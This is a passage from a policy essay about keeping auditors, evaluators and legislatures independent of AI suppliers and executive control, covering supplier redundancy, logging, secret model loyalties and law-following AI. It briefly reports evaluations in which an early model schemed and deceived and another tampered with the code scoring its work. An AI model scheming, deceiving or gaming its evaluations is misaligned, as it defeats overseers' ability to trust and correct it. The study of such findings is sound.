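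*Embedded* evaluators, who work inside a company for long periods, see far more than a visitor would, but they also get to know the staff, and in Tirole's model long relationships make it easier to trade favours. Suppose an embedded evaluator finds 80% of serious problems and an outsider finds 40%. If the outsider reports 95% of what she finds, she reports 38% of all the serious problems. The embedded evaluator reports more than that if he discloses at least 48% of what he finds. He could therefore leave out many problems and still be more useful than the outsider, though the ones he left out might be the worst.

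The European Union relies less on companies' consent. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and require access to a model, including its source code. Under the Act, the Commission's enforcement powers over these developers begin in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission chooses the evaluator, and the company can't lawfully end the relationship over a finding it dislikes.

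Compulsory access removes the company's best threat, but it does not give the Commission its own expertise. The Commission would still need people who understand the models, and many such people have worked for AI companies or hope to. It may also have to ask a company's engineers what a test result means.

Public evaluators have a different weakness if a head of government controls the AI system. The American institute's superiors answer to the president, so it might test a private company's model without fear but find it much harder to publish a critical report on a system the president controlled. A private evaluator funded by donors would be freer to criticize that system, provided someone gave it access.

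### Unwelcome findings that evaluators published

Evaluators have reported bad news about companies whose cooperation they needed. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it. Anthropic published this advice in its report on the finished model. The same year, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat on between 1% and 2% of its task attempts, for example by tampering with the code that scored its work. Britain's institute has said it found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested.

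These cases count against the claim that an evaluator who needs access will keep quiet to protect it. Evaluators have reasons to be candid, since nobody would value the approval of one that never found fault. METR has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access and computing credits. It therefore avoids the pressure that fees put on Andersen, but like Andersen it still depends on the companies it examines.

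The companies could tolerate these findings, though. Apollo's advice concerned an early version, which Anthropic had time to change, and developers already expected people to get around their safeguards. A harder test would be a finding that forced a company to withdraw a profitable model. Counting published criticism also misses whatever evaluators softened or left out, just as outsiders could not read Andersen's internal misgivings until Enron had collapsed.

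### Auditors who use the same AI as the bodies they audit

Most governments have their own auditors. Inspectors general in the United States look for waste and abuse inside federal agencies, and national audit offices such as Britain's examine public spending for parliament. If these bodies use AI from the same suppliers as the agencies they audit, they might lose independence.

An auditor with no divided loyalties can still miss an agency's errors if both use the same AI model. Suppose the agency's model wrongly rejects 1,000 benefit claims a month. An auditor who rechecks the decisions with a different model might catch 800 of the errors. If she uses the same model, it may repeat the reasoning that produced them and catch only 200. Her report would then understate the problem, even though she was honest and careful. A similar problem arose at Enron, where Andersen both advised on deals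 and audited them. Enron's directors took comfort from this arrangement, but an expert witness told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that it was a "terrible idea" because it let the auditor check its own work.

The second is the familiar problem of leverage, which the supplier gains if an audit office can't finish its work without the supplier's model. The office could protect itself fairly cheaply by keeping a second model, or enough staff to recheck a sample of cases by hand. Rechecking by hand is practical for an auditor because it can learn a lot from 500 cases, whereas a benefits agency has to decide every case.

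Inspectors general are in a weaker position against the president. They work inside the executive branch, so an order like the one against Claude can determine which models they may use. But a president can also dismiss them. Trump dismissed more than a dozen at once in January 2025, and a federal judge later held that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. A president who can do that has little need to make inspectors general depend on his AI system, although dependence would attract less attention.

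Auditors may never get to examine some government AI systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems used for surveillance, policing and similar purposes in countries including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. It found that systems run centrally by the executive, particularly by military and security bodies, often escaped formal oversight. It also describes "symbolic safeguards", procedures for holding officials to account that nobody meaningfully enforces. The study can't show how common this is, because it covers only six systems, chosen partly because enough public information about them existed. Where it happens, an auditor needs the legal right to examine the system, and records of how officials used it, before her choice of software can make any difference.

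## Ways to keep oversight independent

An oversight body is independent, for this purpose, if it could lose any one supplier's AI and still gather information, reach a decision and impose a sanction. A government department that runs an AI system for other bodies counts as a supplier too. The loss may hamper the body's work, as long as it can still act in time. For example, suppose an audit office normally reports in six weeks but would need ten without its main model. It is independent if parliament votes in twelve weeks, but not if parliament votes in eight.

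### A test of independence

A parliament or audit office could test itself by asking six questions in order.

| Question | A failed answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Which models and cloud services do we rely on, including those inside other products? | "We use these four products. We don't know what they run on." |
| 2. Who could cut off each one, or order us to stop using it? | "The finance ministry, which we audit." |
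| 3. Without it, could we still get the facts we need? | "We can only read the ministry's files through the ministry's own AI system." |
| 4. Could our staff still judge those facts before the decision is due? | "Nobody here can pick out suspicious payments by hand any more." |
| 5. Could we still impose a sanction, or ask a court to, without serious harm to ourselves? | "Suspending the supplier would close our own office." |
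| 6. When did we last work without it? | "Never, but we have a plan." |

An office has to ask first which model its software contains, because otherwise it can't say who could withdraw that model. Answering the last question checks the first three answers, which are otherwise guesses.

An organisation can be wrong about how dependent it is. In October 2026 the US health department said it would give Anthropic a contract without competition because only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summarising and other fairly ordinary functions. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, told FedScoop that this looked like an admission of dependence (*HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*). But the department had switched Claude off earlier in the year, on President Trump's order, and had managed to "muddle through", as the lawyer David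 Timm put it in FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions*. An audit office in the same position would fail the fourth question if judged by its own account of its needs, but might pass if judged by its record of working without the system, which is better evidence.

An office could pass the whole test and still act on slanted advice, because the questions concern only the loss of a system.

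### Several suppliers and rehearsed switching

The most direct way to reduce dependence is to buy from more than one company. Forethought's report on coups recommends that governments do this for all critical systems, and American agencies have partly done so. The order against Claude tested how easily they could switch suppliers. According to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, about 100 Treasury engineers had used Anthropic's products for programming, and a spokesman said they moved to OpenAI's and Google's "easily". The State Department had built its internal chatbot, StateChat, on several models. Daily Sabah reported that it switched to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was probably good enough for summaries and translations, although OpenAI had released GPT-5 almost seven months earlier. NASA was testing one Claude chatbot and planning another, and had no obvious replacement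 for either.

Most of these uses saved time on tasks that people could do anyway, so the episode provides little evidence about a regulator that investigates only what a model flags.

Institutions can also deliberately rehearse working without their AI systems. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to have tested plans for leaving the technology suppliers that support their critical work. An audit office with 60 analysts could do something similar by switching off its main model for two days a year. Even if the analysts got nothing done on those days, the office would lose only 120 of about 13,000 working days, or roughly 1%. The exercise would be useless if everyone knew the date and finished the hard work the day before.

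Keeping a reserve supplier became cheaper in October 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, agreed new terms with Anthropic that let agencies pay only for what they use, with no minimum purchase, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. An office could hold an account for emergencies at almost no cost, though it would still have to clear the reserve system for confidential files and let staff practise on it. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* cites the analyst firm Gartner as saying that the bills may also be hard to predict.

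### Suppliers that fail together

Suppose an audit office buys an investigation platform from Palantir, an office assistant from Microsoft and a document search tool that runs on Amazon's Bedrock. The office has three suppliers, but all three have offered Claude within their products, so all three tools may run on it. If Anthropic retires the model or changes which requests it refuses, all three tools could change at once. An office that rented three developers' models through Amazon would have a similar weakness, because it would depend on Amazon for all of them.

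In a hypothetical example, each developer has a 2% chance of cutting the office off in any year, each cloud company has a 1% chance, and these events are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing everything in a year |
|---|---|
| One model through one cloud | 3% |
| One model through three clouds | 2% |
| Three models through one cloud | 1% |
| Three models, two on one cloud and one on another | 0.03% |
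| Three models on three clouds | 0.003% |

An institution gains little protection by buying the same model three times. If it uses three models on one cloud, moving one of them to a second cloud makes losing all three about 30 times less likely and takes only one extra contract. This estimate optimistically assumes that suppliers fail independently. A government order could reach every supplier on the same day, so using more than one supplier protects better against company heads than against a president.

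Hidden flaws can spread through a shared AI developer. Forethought proposes that armies buy autonomous weapons from several makers so that no single maker could subvert all the weapons, but adds that this fails if all the makers use AI from the same developer.

An office could require each supplier to name the AI model and cloud provider its product relies on, and to give notice before changing either. This adds little expense, though a small office may not have the bargaining power to insist on it. The safest backup is an open-weight model on the office's own machines, but running it requires specialists.

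### Public models and the people who run them

A public body can also own its AI. The model for parliamentary amendments that Schneier and Sanders describe came from the French government. In September 2025, Switzerland's public universities released Apertus, a general-purpose model that anyone may download and inspect. Public models reduce dependence on companies, but whether they protect oversight depends on who runs them.

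The order against Claude showed the risk of letting one executive agency supply AI to all three branches of government. GSA (2025) had offered Claude to all three for $1, so Congress and the courts did not have to negotiate for themselves. When the order came, GSA took Anthropic off its purchasing schedule and said it "stands with the President". Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the $1 deal was over. Anthropic said in its court complaint, quoted in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, that this made its services unavailable to all three branches.

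There is no evidence that Congress or the courts had to stop any work. A month later, Judge Lin suspended the order, which the court could do without GSA's permission, and GSA then restored Anthropic's products (GSA, 2026).

GSA was only reselling a private product, whereas a state-owned model could give a head of government much more control. For example, a government could build a good model and offer it free to parliament, the courts and the national audit office. If they accepted and let their other contracts lapse, after five years few of their staff would have used anything else. A new prime minister could then, without changing the law, appoint a loyal director to the agency that runs the model.

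If a government director controls the AI system that auditors use, he can read their questions and learn which ministry they suspect. He can instruct the model to treat that ministry's figures as authoritative. If a parliamentary committee becomes troublesome, he can delay its upgrade or close its accounts for a security review. The auditors have no other supplier, and the judges who would hear their complaint use the same system. The government might intervene if a company did this, but here the government itself controls the system.

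For any single national AI project, Forethought recommends oversight by legislative committees and courts, a ban on use for party advantage, and letting several organisations sell access to the models. Parliament could also keep a copy of the model on its own machines, under a board split equally between the parties, like that of the Office of Technology Assessment. The director of the agency that trained the model could then neither switch off that copy nor read the questions put to it. Parliament would have to pay for the machines and staff, and would still rely on the agency for upgrades. The copy would also have any slant the agency had trained into the model.

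Forethought would prefer not to centralise AI development in a single project unless other risks require it. It accepts that centralising might slow a dangerous race between developers and make models easier to protect from theft.

### Published terms and equal access

A group that controls an AI system can't use access to reward its friends if everyone can get that access on the same terms. GSA's October agreement applies this idea to ordinary models by offering the same 40% discount to the executive branch, Congress, the courts, and state, local and tribal governments. A committee investigating Anthropic should therefore pay the same price as any other.

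Discounts and published price lists do not give oversight bodies access to restricted AI models. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* reports that under a recent executive order, some parts of the US government will get frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. If those partners include Congress's auditors, the executive branch could use a model for up to a month before the auditors could examine it. An equal-access rule would give both the model on the same day. An earlier Forethought report goes further, proposing to share even sensitive strategic capabilities with representatives of all political parties.

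Equal terms don't prevent dependence, and a low price may encourage it. The health department gave Claude to its staff in December 2025, after Anthropic's $1 offer, and ten months later it said that no alternative would be adequate. Equal terms also wouldn't stop a company from withdrawing its service from all oversight bodies.

The law required AT&T to serve everyone, so it could not choose its customers. If AI companies had a similar duty to serve the whole government for any lawful purpose, they could not refuse to help with lawful mass surveillance. Under such a duty, Anthropic could not have kept its two restrictions on the Pentagon. A duty to serve only legislatures, courts and auditors would avoid most of this problem, though somebody would have to decide which bodies qualify.

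### Searching for hidden influence

Audits can look for secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions that make a model serve someone other than its declared users. Forethought wants auditors to examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it. It also wants developers to divide the work between teams, so that no one person controls the whole process, and to take a digital fingerprint of each finished model. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's weights, and it changes if they do. An audit office could use it to check that it was still using the version it had tested, but not to detect whether that version was disloyal from the start.

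Independent oversight slows researchers down by adding reviews and permissions, and it reduces secrecy because auditors need to see what companies most want to protect. Giving auditors deep access worked in Anthropic's exercise with four audit teams, but that was an experiment, not a routine inspection of a product that governments use.

Developers can also publish a model specification, a document that describes how they intend a model to behave. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish them for their general models. Forethought proposes that developers show several outside parties the full specification for military and other high-stakes systems, and report how well the models comply. Officials can object to the rules in a published specification, but the document can't reveal a loyalty that someone has built into the model and deliberately left out of the text.

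An oversight body can do some of its own checking by comparing rival AI models. It might write 200 questions about AI regulation, mergers and public contracts, then make a second version of each with the companies' names swapped. Putting both versions to three models would produce 1,200 answers. Reading them at five minutes each would take 100 hours, which most national audit offices could staff. If one model's advice was regularly more favorable when its maker's name appeared, the body would have found a bias. The test would probably miss a bias that appears only in rare circumstances.

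Forethought also suggests having comparable models from different developers monitor each other in sensitive work. This depends on close competition between developers. If one were far ahead, its rivals' models might not be able to interpret the work they were monitoring, and its own models would be unreliable monitors.

### Records and reports of how the executive uses AI

Inspectors with good AI models of their own still need to know how the government used its models. Forethought proposes comprehensive logs of government AI use, which the law would treat as federal records. It also proposes automatic warnings to oversight bodies, better protection for whistleblowers, and more capacity for the Government Accountability Office to audit AI in national security.

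The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) says that using AI does not in itself create a federal record. A prompt or answer probably becomes a record if officials rely on it in a decision, circulate it or save it for official business. An answer that nobody acts on probably does not, and an agency can log everything its staff ask without the log becoming a record.

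Suppose an official asks a model how to delay an inspector's request for documents. The answer is probably a record if she relies on it, but not if she just reads it and closes the window. Her own agency has the main responsibility for deciding. Even if the answer is a record, the agency may be able to destroy it soon afterwards. The National Archives lets agencies discard records they need for less than 180 days as soon as they stop needing them, unless the records serve a financial or legal obligation. Agencies may also discard material used to create a later record once that record exists. The inspector might therefore find a letter refusing the request but nothing about how the official came to write it.

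She also cannot count on the supplier for a copy, since government contracts often require the company to keep no data. If a company does hold the only copy, the public will struggle to get it. National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?* notes that no federal appeals court has yet ruled directly on chatbot histories, but that the freedom of information law generally does not cover private material an agency never obtained.

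The US Army set a stricter rule in an August 2025 memo, which requires those who run its AI systems to retain all prompts and AI-generated content as official records, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army's Garciga Issues Memo on AI Compliance With FOIA, RM*. So a very large organisation can keep logs, at least in principle. The logs must be stored and secured, and they raise privacy concerns. Officials may also stop asking useful questions, as staff at the British technology department did when their seniors feared that Downing Street could see the questions.

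Logs are useless if nobody reads them, and there would be a great many. More than 3.4 million people across the American government used AI in May 2026, an official told FedScoop (*Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). If each sent five prompts a day, there would be 17 million prompts to check daily. An automatic warning system could search them, but false alarms would be a problem. If one prompt in a million were improper, and the system caught 90% of those but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, it would send a congressional committee about 15 real cases and 17,000 false ones each day. Restricting the system to surveillance, policing and military uses, as Forethought mainly intends, would reduce the number of alerts but not the proportion that are false, unless misuse is more common in those areas.

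The House's defence bill, passed by 219 votes to 206 in July 2026, would create a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. This would help the department find its own faults, but it is a milder form of reporting than a warning that goes straight to Congress. At that point the Senate had not begun to debate its version, which restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives, as Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. Other legislatures could copy this sanction, which is easy to impose.

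Whistleblowers can report things that logs don't record. Forethought wants national security whistleblowers to be free to speak directly to Congress. Their complaints now go partly through the executive branch, and in 2019 the acting director of national intelligence initially withheld from Congress a complaint about military aid to Ukraine. Direct reporting carries some risk of leaks, and it becomes less useful as AI replaces the people who might have used it. For the second reason, Forethought suggests in its report on coups that AI systems should alert independent parties if anyone asks for help with a coup.

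### AI that follows the law

Human soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, and Forethought notes that South Korean commanders did so during the 2024 constitutional crisis. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for demand them.

Proposals for law-following AI draw on the law on human agents. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains, an employee who breaks the law for an employer remains answerable for it, so employers can't escape the law by having someone else do the illegal part. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify that AI agents will obey the law before giving them public power.

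No government appears to have adopted such a requirement. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a meeting about the idea, which was still at the research stage when the paper was published. Researchers have not yet settled which laws an agent should follow or how sure it should be that an action is illegal before it refuses. Refusing too readily would make an agent useless in an emergency, but it would miss most abuses if it refused only in obvious cases.

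*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that lawmakers wrote existing laws for people, which makes them harder to apply to AI. Many offences depend on intent, a concept that does not transfer easily to software. Some acts are also harmless when a person does them but harmful at the scale of AI. A police officer who looks up one protester's public posts may do little damage, but a system that does this for every citizen creates mass surveillance, perhaps without breaking any law.

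The head of government may also control what counts as lawful in practice, if his own lawyers interpret the law for the AI system and the courts take a year to correct them. Forethought mentions a narrower rule, that government AI must not help to undermine the constitutional order. This rule would be easier to defend politically, though deciding what undermines the constitution is hard too.

Law-following AI addresses unlawful orders, but the argument from dependence is mostly about lawful omissions. For example, an inspector commits no crime if she softens a paragraph about the company that supplies her AI, so a law-abiding model would still help her do it.

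*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, with each checking the others. This describes the systems' influence well, but it may distract from the people who control them. If a system refuses its controller's order, the controller can soon start retraining it, so the refusal is a lasting check only if somebody else has a say in how the system is trained.

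### How widely to share dangerous capabilities

Sharing the strongest models widely would give whoever controls them less power over people who want access, but it would also give more people the means to do harm, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their cyber models. Ordinary products also raise this concern. According to FedScoop, Congress's watchdog found that Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini all gave information that it said could help someone carry out a terrorist attack.

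Forethought mostly agrees that some capabilities are too dangerous to publish, but objects to leaving them with a single actor. It would decide access case by case. Most people should have AI that is good at strategy, because broad access stops anyone from gaining an overwhelming advantage. Defenders of critical systems should get cyber capabilities first. Few should have military capabilities, and several public bodies should watch those who do. Developers' employees and auditors should get the ability to automate AI research.

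A government can give its overseers access to a dangerous model without opening it to everyone, and the extra risk of a leak is modest because oversight bodies are few. Suppose 50 companies have unrestricted access, and each organisation with access has a 1% chance a year of letting the model leak. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 39%. Adding an audit office, two legislative committees and a court's technical adviser raises it to about 42%, while giving access to 500 organisations would raise it to about 99%.

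People who favour tight restrictions could reply that public bodies may be worse at security than banks. If each of the four had a 5% chance of a leak, the total risk would be much higher, at about 51%. The overseers could instead use the model at a secure site run by the developer or the executive. But whoever ran the site could watch them work, so the target of an investigation might learn of it before it had properly begun. A court or another body with no stake in the investigation would have to keep the site's logs.
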